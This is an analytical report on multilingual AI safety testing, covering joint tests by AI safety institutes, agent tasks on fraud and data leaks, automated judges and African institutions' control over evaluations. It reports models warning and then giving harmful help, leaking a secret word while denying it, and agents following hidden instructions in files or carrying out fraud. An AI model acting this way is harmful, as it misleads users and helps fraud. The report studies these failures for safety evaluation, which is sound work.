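Chen and colleagues gave each method about half an hour of training on one H200, a GPU with more memory than an H100. For 150 methods, that is 75 GPU-hours, or about $210 at the H100 price. Reserving one GPU for each of the five agents for the full 48 hours would take 240 GPU-hours and cost about $660. Both estimates would be somewhat higher at the H200 price, and scoring the models would cost extra.

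The agents cost more than the GPUs, at roughly $4 an hour each in API charges. Running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, just within one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's usual research grants. Other agent studies are far more expensive. In April 2026, Anthropic reported spending about $18,000 on 800 agent-hours of research into how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one, or about $22 an hour including the cost of training models.

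| Study | Access it needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili test on a closed model | API | $10 |
| Swahili test on a small open model | Weights | $11 |
| Retraining that model and checking it | Weights | $550 |
| Agents' search for a fix to one problem | Weights, and an API for the agents | $1,170 to $1,620 |
| Anthropic's April agent study | Weights, and an API for the agents | $18,000 |
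| Safety training of an unfinished Claude model | Anthropic's internal versions | Not for sale |

The first four are within reach of a modest grant, though the costs leave out people's time.

### Whether agents now matter as much as GPUs

API charges for the agents make up 60% to 80% of the total cost of searching for a fix to one problem. A donated GPU would therefore cover less of this cost than API credits would. GPUs are still the main computing cost for retraining without agents.

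Agents may also make up for some of the missing supervision that employers described to MATS Research. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from experienced researchers' written ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. A student without a supervisor might therefore do useful work on a well-defined problem. The code for the study is public, as is the code for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April study in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that a shortage of human researchers was holding back progress.

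Agents do much worse without a clear score to aim for. R&D World describes a July 2026 experiment in which researchers gave agents six days, thousands of dollars in API and GPU resources, and questions from two unpublished papers. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found that the agents misjudged what was worth publishing and struggled to abandon approaches that weren't working. A student without a supervisor might not recognise those mistakes.

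The savings are also smaller where salaries are lower. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, nearly 40 times the cost of an agent. If a Kenyan researcher costs $1,000 for a 160-hour month, the hourly cost is $6.25, only about one and a half times that of an agent. Agents can still work all night, but a Kenyan university has less reason to spend scarce dollars on them instead of hiring another person.

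The agents in both studies used Claude, so a researcher in Ethiopia would have to use another company's model. Open-weight agents could soon make researchers less dependent on access from such companies. If the three-month lag holds for research tasks, some of these agents may already match those from the August study, although a researcher would still need computers to run them.

Cheap agents also make good tests more valuable, because an agent can only improve what a test measures. Public tests already exist for many failures in English, but a Swahili speaker may have to write and check tests in Swahili before agents can start work.

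## Tests of AI safety across languages and countries

In early 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a much larger test similar to the Swahili study. It gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, harmful requests in ten languages, and speakers of each language judged the answers. The network published a short account that February, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full results are in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The institutes were mainly trying out test methods, and they treat the results as indications.

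### Ten languages, two models

The test started from 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts using both human and machine translation. An automated judge, an AI model that scores another model's answers, marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Human reviewers then marked the same answers, and their verdict counted where the two differed.

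Across languages, reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptance rates were slightly higher in English overall, and rates in every other language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English rate. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In those tests, reviewers accepted only about half of at least one model's answers in Japanese, Korean and Swahili.

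| Language | Disagreement between judge and humans | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Jailbreaks worked more often than in English (33% against 23% for one model) |
| Telugu | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English; many answers had nothing to do with the question |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | About two-thirds of answers to jailbreaks were acceptable |
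| Farsi | 8.9% | 21 of 496 answers were unacceptable in Farsi but acceptable in English |
| French | 8.3% | Over 90% of answers were acceptable, except on jailbreaks |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category |
| Malay | 5% or less | Models warned the user, then helped anyway |
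| Cantonese | 5% or less | About as safe as English, though most answers were in English or Mandarin |
| English | 5% or less | Privacy safeguards were weaker than in other languages |

The results are not fully comparable across languages because reviewers in Farsi and Cantonese worked with only some of the prompts and had no jailbreaks, the hardest category. Results on jailbreaks were also poor in Japanese and Korean, so the problem isn't confined to low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few datasets for training or testing AI.

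The most common failure was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave at least some of the harmful help. One Kiswahili answer revealed a secret word while stating that it would not. In another failure, a model refused to disclose secret defence information but suggested sending such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers. The automated judge accepted this answer, and spotting the problem took some knowledge of Farsi speakers' habits.

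Poor language skills can also make a model look safer than it is. The Telugu reviewer marked many answers as harmless only because they were irrelevant or incomprehensible. If the next version understood Telugu better, its safety score could fall. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly argues that most multilingual safety tests only check whether a model refuses, so they can mistake bad grammar for safety and miss a model that goes along with a user's dangerous assumption.

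### What the automated judge missed

An automated judge can agree with people most of the time and still miss most of the unacceptable answers. Japan's institute published enough detail to check this for 800 Japanese answers to prompts that were not jailbreaks. Human reviewers found 111 of the answers unacceptable. The judge accepted 59 of those (53%) and never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted. It disagreed with them about acceptability in only 7% of cases because most answers were acceptable, but a developer who relied on it would have estimated the failure rate at 6.5% instead of 13.9%.

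The low disagreement in Kiswahili is therefore weak evidence that the judge caught most of the failures in that language. Reviewers could also see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree. Some of the disagreement in the table concerns only whether an answer counted as a refusal. In French, for instance, the judge and the humans agreed about acceptability 97% of the time.

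These errors matter most when the judge is worse in one language than in another. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are unsafe in English and 20% in Telugu, and that the judge catches 80% of the unsafe English answers but only 40% of the Telugu ones. The measured failure rate will be 8% in both languages, which hides the difference between them.

Many researchers do not check for this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of such tests, includes an Arabic study that did not compare any of its AI judge's verdicts with a human's. Another study reported a very high correlation with experts' grades (0.948), but gave only a combined figure for two languages.

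### Agents that commit fraud or leak data

In July 2025 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested AI agents that could use tools, for example to read files and send messages. Its *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The tools were simulated, so the tests could not cause real harm. One of the two agents ran on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open-weight model.

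In 93 of the tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In another 38, the user's request was harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden harmful instruction. The remaining 25 tasks were harmless requests that an agent could handle unsafely, for example by sending private information to the wrong person.

The larger model passed 46% of all tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The network found no consistent pattern across languages. But these averages combine refusals with harmless tasks that agents often failed for technical reasons. The pattern is clearer for the 93 harmful requests alone, in the six languages for which the institutes give figures:

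| Language | Harmful requests refused, larger model | Harmful requests refused, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49% | 33% |
| Japanese | 44% | 27% |
| Hindi | 41% | 31% |
| Kiswahili | 33% | 13% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 31% | 26% |
| Telugu | 22% | 19% |

Both models refused most often in English. Each figure has a margin of error of up to ten points, so the order of the other languages is uncertain, but the gaps between English and both Kiswahili and Telugu are fairly large.

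The fraud tasks with hidden instructions showed the opposite pattern, with the larger model passing all 13 in Kiswahili and only four in English. It may have done better in Kiswahili because it read the text less well and overlooked the instructions, in which case improving its Kiswahili would make it less safe.

Automated judging was much less reliable for agents than for chatbots. Of the two AI models used as judges, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The network found the highest disagreement rates in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute reported rates of 38% and 42% for Kiswahili. Human reviewers passed only about 35% of the Kiswahili tasks, so a judge that failed every task would have disagreed with them less often than either AI model did.

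The ranking of languages is less certain than the general problem. Australia's institute reports disagreement rates of 34% to 65% for Mandarin, depending on the judge and the type of risk, and the upper end of that range is well above the 35% to 40% for Telugu. The institutes may have treated unclear results differently.

To make the agent safer in Telugu, Canada's institute tried a small filter that checks requests before they reach it. The filter flagged 99% of the fraud requests and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. These rates are high, but the institute doesn't report how often the filter flagged harmless requests. It might also block ordinary Telugu requests, which would make the agent useless.

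The cybersecurity strand, which did not compare languages, shows how much results can vary by chance. Institutes gave two open-weight models 119 hacking exercises and ran each one ten times. On the easier set, one model solved 49% of the exercises on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so for 57%. In the language tests, the network ran each task only once per model, so a single request that a model refused in English and accepted in Telugu proves little. Averages over many tasks are more reliable. The network also found that allowing more than a million tokens per attempt hardly helped and that uncertainty levelled off after about five attempts. Both findings are useful to teams with little money.

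### Whether the gaps have narrowed

Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are now old models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute. It reran MultiJail, an older test in ten languages, on 13 models, most of them newer. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and to 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. Lee and colleagues conclude that the gap has largely closed for the leading models.

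| Model | Extra unsafe answers in the three low-resource languages |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 points |
| EXAONE 3.5 (7.8 billion parameters) | +9.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | +17.4 points |

The last three models in the table account for the whole average gap, which is about zero across the other ten. These three have open weights, and two are small models from 2024, so their age may explain some of the difference. All three are also the kind of model that a university or start-up with little money is likely to use. The gap has therefore closed mainly for people who can use the leading companies' products.

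Two details of the analysis are doubtful. Lee and colleagues write that every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point of equal safety, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. They also report that the overall gap of 2.3 points is not statistically significant. This is surprising for a test with 81,900 answers, and the size of the gap is a better guide than the significance test.

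A second test from 2026 covers newer models but only well-resourced languages. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, scoring a refusal as 1 and full compliance as 0. Among the 12 models with usable results, seven had a lower combined score across the four languages than in English alone, three had a higher one and two were unchanged. The average drop was 0.03, or about 0.04 if English is left out of the combined score. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to about 0.49 in the other three languages.

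The other two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 in every language because the companies' filters blocked all the prompts before they reached the models. The filters protect users against these prompts, but the scores don't show how the models would respond to a harmful request that the filters missed.

AI models also wrote, translated and scored the prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live*, so scoring that is less accurate in some languages could hide part of a safety gap between languages. None of these results covers agents or the models released in autumn 2026.

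Some tests cover African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) is a benchmark for the filters that check requests and answers. Every family of models scored highest in English, where the best score was almost 99 out of 100. The researchers warn that such English results give a misleading idea of performance in low-resource languages.

### Looking inside small models

A model that fails to refuse a harmful request in Swahili may lack an internal warning signal, or may have one that doesn't lead to a refusal. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for this signal in small open-weight models, using harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers on the team corrected machine translations of the questions, then wrote a second version of each in a more natural local style.

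As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful English requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Call the result *e*. It captures how the model's internal activity changes when an English request is harmful. They calculated the same difference for each African language, *a*, and measured how much of the English change was present in it:

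share retained = (*e* · *a*) ÷ (*e* · *e*) × 100%

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The share is 100% if a harmful request shifts the model's activity as far in the English direction as it does in English, 0% if the shift is unrelated to that direction, and negative if the shift goes the opposite way. The table gives the results for direct translations at one middle layer.

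| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |

Only Llama in Swahili retained more than 10%. The local versions gave similar results, so unfamiliar idioms were not the main problem. The English warning signal seems to be missing for most of these models and languages.

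The measure is indirect, because a model could refuse Swahili requests through some other internal mechanism. Lee and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a Llama model of about the same size had the largest safety gap in their test, even though Llama retained the most in Swahili. However, that gap also includes Bengali and Javanese.

### Language or country

Translating a request changes its language but not its setting. A question about an American bank is still about an American bank when translated into Swahili. To separate the effects of language and setting, Lee and colleagues wrote four versions of each of 670 harmful requests, in English or Korean and with American or Korean places and institutions. Another 565 requests had no particular setting, so they needed only an English and a Korean version. Experts had listed the harmful details that an answer might contain,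 and three automated judges checked for them. Scores ranged from 0 (safe) to 100, and more dangerous details raised the score more.

Changing the language from English to Korean made answers safer, lowering the average risk score by about ten points. Changing to a Korean setting lowered it by about four, although the researchers had expected Korean settings to get past safeguards designed for the United States. For requests without a particular setting, the change of language lowered the score in 12 of the 14 models.

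Much of that effect probably came from how the team made the requests. Experts had refined the English requests against American models until they worked, and translation may have made them less effective. When Lee and colleagues used short, direct requests instead, the average language effect fell to about one point. Closed models still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, but open-weight models complied six points more often. Models also refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean, so some of the apparent safety was general caution.

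South Korea is a high-income country with a lot of digital text, so these numbers may not apply to Kenya or India. The design could still be useful there. For example, a Kenyan team could write the same fraud scenario in English and Swahili, once with an American bank and once with a Kenyan mobile-money service.

The network's agent test has one example of a country effect from a lower-income country. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks, including one in which the agent poses as a salesperson and gives a customer a mobile-money payment code. Both agents carried out this task in English and Telugu. Translated American tests would probably not have revealed the failure, because the gap was in knowledge of Kenyan payments rather than in language. In another of Kenya's tasks, involving a fake message from a phone company, both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. Language seems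 to have made the difference in that task, though with only one run it could be chance.

### How much depends on who judges

Reviewers can disagree because of their country, language, age or personal taste, and the joint tests cannot separate these causes. A single native speaker judged the Telugu answers in the first test, so the test cannot distinguish that person's taste from the views of Telugu speakers in general. Neither test broke its results down by age.

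Individual judgment affects test results. South Korea's institute had four reviewers, who sometimes disagreed strongly with each other and sometimes changed their own minds on a second reading. More specific questions seem to make reviewers more consistent. When Lee and colleagues asked two reviewers whether answers contained particular harmful details, the two agreed on 94% of 1,489 items.

Comparisons between countries can also reflect differences in how institutes follow the test rules. Japan and Australia both report results for the agent test in English. The smaller model's pass rate on the 25 harmless requests is 28% in Japan's account and 12% in Australia's, a difference of four tasks. Australia's institute attributes the low score mainly to tools that failed. The two institutes may have handled those failures differently, which has little to do with national values.

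Some disagreements come from differences in national law. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt asked for help copying a T. S. Eliot poem that is out of copyright in Canada, so the prompt no longer tested anything. A Cantonese speaker living under a different law could fairly have judged the answer differently.

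*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* summarises the best evidence here for using local reviewers, which comes from research on cultural harm across 11 cultures and subjects such as religion, migration and corruption. Local reviewers found insensitive or harmful content in answers that had passed standard tests for toxic language. This shows that people can see problems that a general-purpose score misses, but not that outsiders would have missed them, because the research compared local reviewers with a score rather than with reviewers from elsewhere.

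A better experiment would have several French speakers in France and several in Senegal judge the same answers, with a range of ages in each group. Everyone would judge some answers twice. Differences between the groups would then reflect country more than language, and changes between a person's first and second judgments would show how much of the disagreement came from individual inconsistency.

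### Whether local knowledge requires local researchers

These studies are good evidence that people who know a language and a place can find failures that English tests and automated judges miss, but much weaker evidence that those people need to be researchers with their own compute. In both joint tests, Singapore's institute ran the models for all the languages and sent the answers out for review, so reviewers needed little more than a spreadsheet.

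Reviewers didn't always need to live where people mainly speak the language. Canada's institute handled Telugu and Farsi as well as Cantonese, and its reviewers found some of the clearest failures in the first test. Hired reviewers or emigrants may therefore be enough for much of this work. But the Cantonese case suggests that people abroad may apply the wrong country's law or norms. They may also be slow to hear of new scams, though someone who left Kenya recently would still know how mobile money works.

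Writing new tests takes more local knowledge than judging answers to old ones. Kenya's payment-code task came from people who knew which frauds to look for, but it did not take many GPUs. A skilled person could write such a task on a laptop, and someone else could run it.

Oppong and colleagues' study needed compute and access to model weights, but only for small models. The team came from universities in several African countries, including Uganda, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Ghana and South Africa, and from universities in Europe and North America. African researchers chose the question and analysed the results as well as supplying translations. The study does not rule out that a comparable team without African members could have hired translators and reached the same findings.

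### Whether anyone fixed the failures

The network offered its findings as feedback for developers, but its report on the first test mentions no fix by Mistral or by Google, which makes Gemma. The report also keeps the two models' results anonymous, so readers cannot tell which company's model did worse. Anonymity may have made companies more willing to cooperate, but it reduced the pressure on them to act on the findings.

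Later models give only indirect evidence. Mistral Large 3 still had an 8.8-point gap between high- and low-resource languages in Lee and colleagues' test, so Mistral does not seem to have solved the problem in general. The small gaps for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could come from better multilingual training unrelated to these reports.

In the work on cultural harm, researchers retrained models on local reviewers' judgments, which substantially reduced harmful answers and often improved answers to ordinary questions. In a separate study, several of the same researchers adjusted about 3% of a model's parameters and improved safety in all ten languages they tested, including Swahili and Bengali. The researchers made these changes to research copies of the models, so a company would still have to adopt them before they protected its users.

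The clearest documented change was to the network's own methods. After reviewers commented on the first test, the institutes kept the automated verdicts off the main review sheet in the second test and added a second judge for comparison. People from several countries, including Kenya, contributed to this improvement in safety practice.

To document that a model has been fixed, someone would have to run the same prompts on the developer's next version. The network published its prompts, so this would be fairly cheap. At the Swahili study's 2.5 cents an answer, running all 699 prompts in ten languages on one model would cost about $175. Reviewing the 6,990 answers at two minutes each would take about 230 hours.

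## Who controls evaluations that African institutions take part in

When the International Network tested chatbots and agents in different languages, Kenya's institute supplied knowledge of Kiswahili and Kenyan fraud, while Singapore's institute ran the models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask whether such participation gives African institutions any authority over an evaluation. They studied twelve African projects and the roles of ten institutes in three joint exercises, and concluded that current arrangements bring in more participants without giving them much control.

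An evaluation can be called independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and can publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and they need an institution that will last long enough to keep testing.

### Power, access, adequacy and independence

Power, one of the four dimensions of the paper's framework, is divided into design authority and infrastructure authority. An institution may have design authority over a whole evaluation framework, including its categories of harm and scoring rules, or only over content, such as a set of tasks that it adds to somebody else's test. Infrastructure authority is control over the compute, models, data and funding.

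Access means the terms on which evaluators get resources, including who is eligible, how long the arrangement lasts and whether they run the models themselves. Adequacy covers both technical rigour and how well a test fits the place it is meant to describe. Independence means evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and continue their work without anyone else's approval.

In the Swahili study, a researcher who writes the requests and the scoring rules has design authority. They also have infrastructure authority if they run an open-weight model on the university's own GPU. If they use a closed model with free credits instead, the provider could end the study by withdrawing access.

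Adan and colleagues combine the two parts of power into four arrangements:

| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls some or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Others lead the design | Extractive collaboration | Execution without design |
| The evaluator leads the design | Dependent innovation | Constrained independence |

### The twelve projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories for evaluations from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. They found over 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept twelve projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation to describe at least two of the four dimensions. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed disagreements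 until they reached consensus.

| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test in ten languages (Kenya's part) | External | External | None |
| Joint test of agents (Kenya's part) | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Uhura, science questions and truthfulness | African-led | External | Partial |
| AfroBench, language tasks | African-led | External | Partial |
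| IrokoBench, language tasks | African-led | External | Partial |
| InkubaLM, a small South African language model | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI, speech recognition | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti, sentiment in tweets | African-led | African-led | High |
| Cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| Fetal ultrasound | External | External | Not assessed |
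| Critique of a medical benchmark | African-led | None used | Critique only |
| Review of AI in African universities | African-led | None used | Analysis only |

The last two projects ran no models. No African researcher had a documented role in the design or analysis of the medical-bias and ultrasound studies, so the team could not rate an African evaluator's independence.

The twelve projects are not a representative sample, because requiring public documents favours projects that finished. Most also have little to do with safety in the sense of dangerous or harmful behaviour. Five measure how well models handle African languages, and four concern medicine or education. Uhura, one of the three that Adan and colleagues class as multilingual safety tests, consists of translated questions about school science and common misconceptions.

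### Kenya's institute

In the first language test, in February 2025, Kenya's institute judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. The institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore's institute wrote the guide for reviewers, built the tool for calculating results and led the overall analysis. Adan and colleagues found no documentation that Kenya acted independently in this test.

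Kenya had a larger role in the agent test that July. Kenya's institute wrote its ten fraud tasks, built the simulated tools an agent would need for them, translated the full set of tasks into Kiswahili, judged the results and helped analyse records from the cybersecurity exercises. Singapore's institute still ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and set the scoring framework. Adan and colleagues therefore raised their rating of Kenya's independence only to "minimal" and classed both tests as extractive collaboration.

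Kenya's ten tasks were only about 6% of the 156 in each language. However, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists eight sources of tasks, and Kenya's set is the only one that did not come from an existing public benchmark. Adan and colleagues also credit France with new tasks, but the tasks that Seah and colleagues attribute to France came from the AgentDojo benchmark. Kenya's contribution to the design may therefore have been more distinctive than the coding suggests.

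Kenya also had more opportunity to repeat the first test than the coding implies. Adan and colleagues write that the records show no right for Kenya to do so, but *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes put the prompts and measures on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, for public use. Both models have open weights, so Kenya's institute could have rerun the Kiswahili prompts without anyone's approval, for about $35 plus reviewers' time. This would not have given the institute a say in the harms or scoring rules of the next joint test. The agent test would be harder to repeat because one of its two models was closed.

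### Benchmarks that depend on credits

Members of Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages, designed the AfroBench and IrokoBench benchmarks, but companies supplied much of the compute and model access. Adan and colleagues class both benchmarks as dependent innovation.

AfroBench combines 22 datasets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages, and its team used credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI. *AfroBench* (2023), which the team has since revised, reports that general-purpose language models did worse than models trained for particular tasks, and much worse in African languages than in English, though the language gap was smaller for closed models such as GPT-4o. The team has since added newer models, including GPT-4.1, to a smaller version that is cheaper to run, so it could continue for a while without guaranteed long-term compute.

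To build *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) had people translate three tests into 17 African languages. The project relied on support from the Lacuna Fund, Oracle, OpenAI, Google and Cohere For AI. All of this support was short-term, and each source required a separate application, which takes researchers time that a count of GPU-hours does not include.

Adan and colleagues do not seem to apply their own rule consistently to these projects. They say they treat foundation grants as giving evaluators infrastructure authority, and provider credits as giving them partial authority. They code this authority as partial for InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI trained with Microsoft credits, but as external for AfroBench, IrokoBench and Uhura, which also used credits. One possible reason is that Lelapa tested a model it owned, while the other teams also needed access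 to companies' models.

If all three counted as partial, they would move from dependent innovation to constrained independence. Only the two projects that ran no models would remain in the dependent group. Their independence ratings could stay the same, so the main pattern would hold, but the boundary between the two groups is less clear than it looks.

### Sunbird AI

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, is one of two cases with high independence. Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, wanted to know how much recorded speech a team needs to build a useful speech-recognition system. They retrained Whisper, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on eight different amounts of speech in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. They then tested each version on the same 1,000 recordings, using the word error rate:

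(wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript × 100%

The error rate fell from 47.6% after training on one hour of speech to 12.5% after 50 hours and 7.1% after about 1,400 hours. Most of the improvement came from the first 50 hours, which is encouraging for communities that cannot collect thousands of hours of speech.

Adan and colleagues write that the study used about 20 GPU-hours in total, but the longest training run alone took roughly that long. The eight training runs took about 86 hours, and testing took another 27. On one GPU, that makes 113 GPU-hours, or about $310 at the October 2026 hourly price of an H100. This total excludes the training of a separate model for Kikuyu, a Kenyan language.

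Adan and colleagues say that a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, paid for the GPUs. Akera and colleagues do not mention the grant in their paper. The Hewlett Foundation's *Sunbird AI* page lists $750,000 for general operating costs over three years from June 2021, followed by a renewal. The first grant should have ended more than a year before the paper appeared, so if Hewlett did pay, the renewal is the more likely source.

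Compute was a tiny part of what Sunbird needed. The estimated bill for the Kinyarwanda experiments is about 0.04% of the first grant. General operating support can pay for salaries and an office, and it lets an organisation choose its own projects. This fits Adan and colleagues' argument that lasting institutions matter more than grants for single projects.

Controlling the test data also lets a team correct faulty reference transcripts before concluding that the model is at fault. In the Kikuyu experiment, Akera and colleagues used automatic rules to identify noisy or unclear reference transcripts, and attributed 38.6% of the high-error cases to them.

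### The ultrasound study

A study of fetal ultrasound scans, run entirely on a single consumer GPU, is the clearest case in which hardware was not the obstacle. A team in Barcelona trained an image model on Spanish scans, checked it on Danish ones and tested it on scans of 120 patients from hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria.

Ten of the paper's co-authors were from African institutions, but it credits them only with collecting images. Adan and colleagues conclude that the hospitals lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation. Their conclusion is plausible, but the documents do not show whether the hospitals wanted a larger role. Some clinicians may have preferred to leave the programming to others.

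The study was also useful even though outsiders controlled it. After the team adapted it with scans from a few local patients, the model scored above 0.98 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital could benefit from that result without having designed the test, but it would still depend on the Barcelona team, or someone with similar skills, to recheck the model when the hospital's equipment or patients changed.

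### Ten institutes in three joint exercises

A lack of money might explain why Kenya's institute did not run models. To test this, Adan and colleagues coded every member's role in the network's three published joint exercises (a pilot in November 2024 and tests in February and July 2025). Nine of the ten members are from high-income economies.

| Institute | Exercises it led or helped lead | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
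|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model runs in any exercise. It translated prompts, judged answers and wrote analyses, but designed no new parts. Low national income cannot explain Canada's role, so it may not explain Kenya's either. The framework's rules would also classify Canada's part as extractive collaboration, a label that doesn't fit a rich government working voluntarily with its allies very well.

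Kenya looks less unusual when each exercise is considered separately. In February 2025, six of the ten members have no documented model runs, and five of those six are high-income. In July 2025, Japan, Canada and Kenya have none. Kenya does stand out among the four institutes that designed new parts of the July exercise without leading it, because the other three also ran models. But that is one institute in one exercise, and Kenya is the only lower-income member, so the comparison cannot separate income from anything else particular to Kenya.

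The records are also incomplete. The pilot's report names only the three leading institutes, so the roles of the other seven are unknown. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other institutes, and that documents cannot show whether an institute chose its role or had no alternative. They plan to interview participants. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented compute of its own, so a lack of compute may have limited its choice of role.

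Adan and colleagues also link the automated judges' poor results in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili to how little control speakers of those languages had over the agent test. The earlier test does not fit that pattern, because the judge did worst in Japanese even though Japan helped lead it.

### How much follows from the definitions

Adan and colleagues report that only Sunbird and SAfriSenti, whose teams had both kinds of authority, reached high independence. They accept that this result follows partly from their definitions, since independence includes being able to run and repeat tests. But they argue that the cases also show that design authority alone never raised independence above partial.

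That finding also follows from the definitions. A "partial" rating means a team controls its design and publication but depends on infrastructure that others can withdraw. A "high" rating also requires control over running the tests, so a team without that control could not have scored higher. The cases show that such arrangements exist, but not that outside infrastructure made anyone less willing or able to criticise a model.

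Testing that claim would require a measure of independence that does not depend on infrastructure. One possible measure is whether a team publishes results that embarrass its sponsor. AfroBench's team used Google and OpenAI credits and still reported that the companies' models did worse than specialised ones. Another is whether the team tests the sponsor's next model, which AfroBench's team did with both companies. The team looks fairly independent on these measures, but readers cannot tell from one published paper whether it avoided other questions for fear of losing its credits.

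The small number of cases is also a problem. Only eight of the twelve have a rating from none to high. Two of those are Kenya's parts in the joint tests, which also appear in the study of the ten institutes, so the second dataset is not a fully independent check on the first. Three researchers decided the ratings together, and the paper gives no statistic for how often they initially agreed. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the University of the Witwatersrand, one of the two universities behind SAfriSenti, which received a high rating. The paper does include the evidence for each rating, so readers can judge for themselves.

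### Whether independence improves safety findings

Adan and colleagues did not measure whether independent teams find more failures or more serious ones, and their cases suggest no simple relationship between independence and the failures found. Of the three multilingual safety projects, only the agent test included risks defined from an African context, and Kenya had minimal independence in it. Uhura's team had more control but translated its questions from English benchmarks. The two projects with the highest independence studied speech recognition and sentiment, not harmful behaviour.

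There are still reasons to expect control to help. A team that can run models can follow up a surprising result at once, test the next version without waiting for another joint exercise, and investigate questions that the leading institutes did not think of. In the agent test, South Korea's institute varied temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. It tried 11 settings with five runs at each and found no significant effect on safety. France's institute noticed an unnecessary step in the instructions for the automated judge, since the testers already knew whether each task was malicious. It tried a simpler version on a model it hosted itself.

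With the same freedom, Kenya's institute could have run its ten tasks several times instead of once to learn which failures were due to chance. This is probably the best argument in the joint tests for letting more institutes run models, but it concerns better methods and does not show that more independent institutes found more harms.

Central control also makes results easier to compare. Singapore's institute ran every language with the same tools and settings, so differences between languages were less likely to come from differences in set-up. The network could keep this advantage and still give each institute some control by keeping one common test and giving institutes the means to run extra ones.

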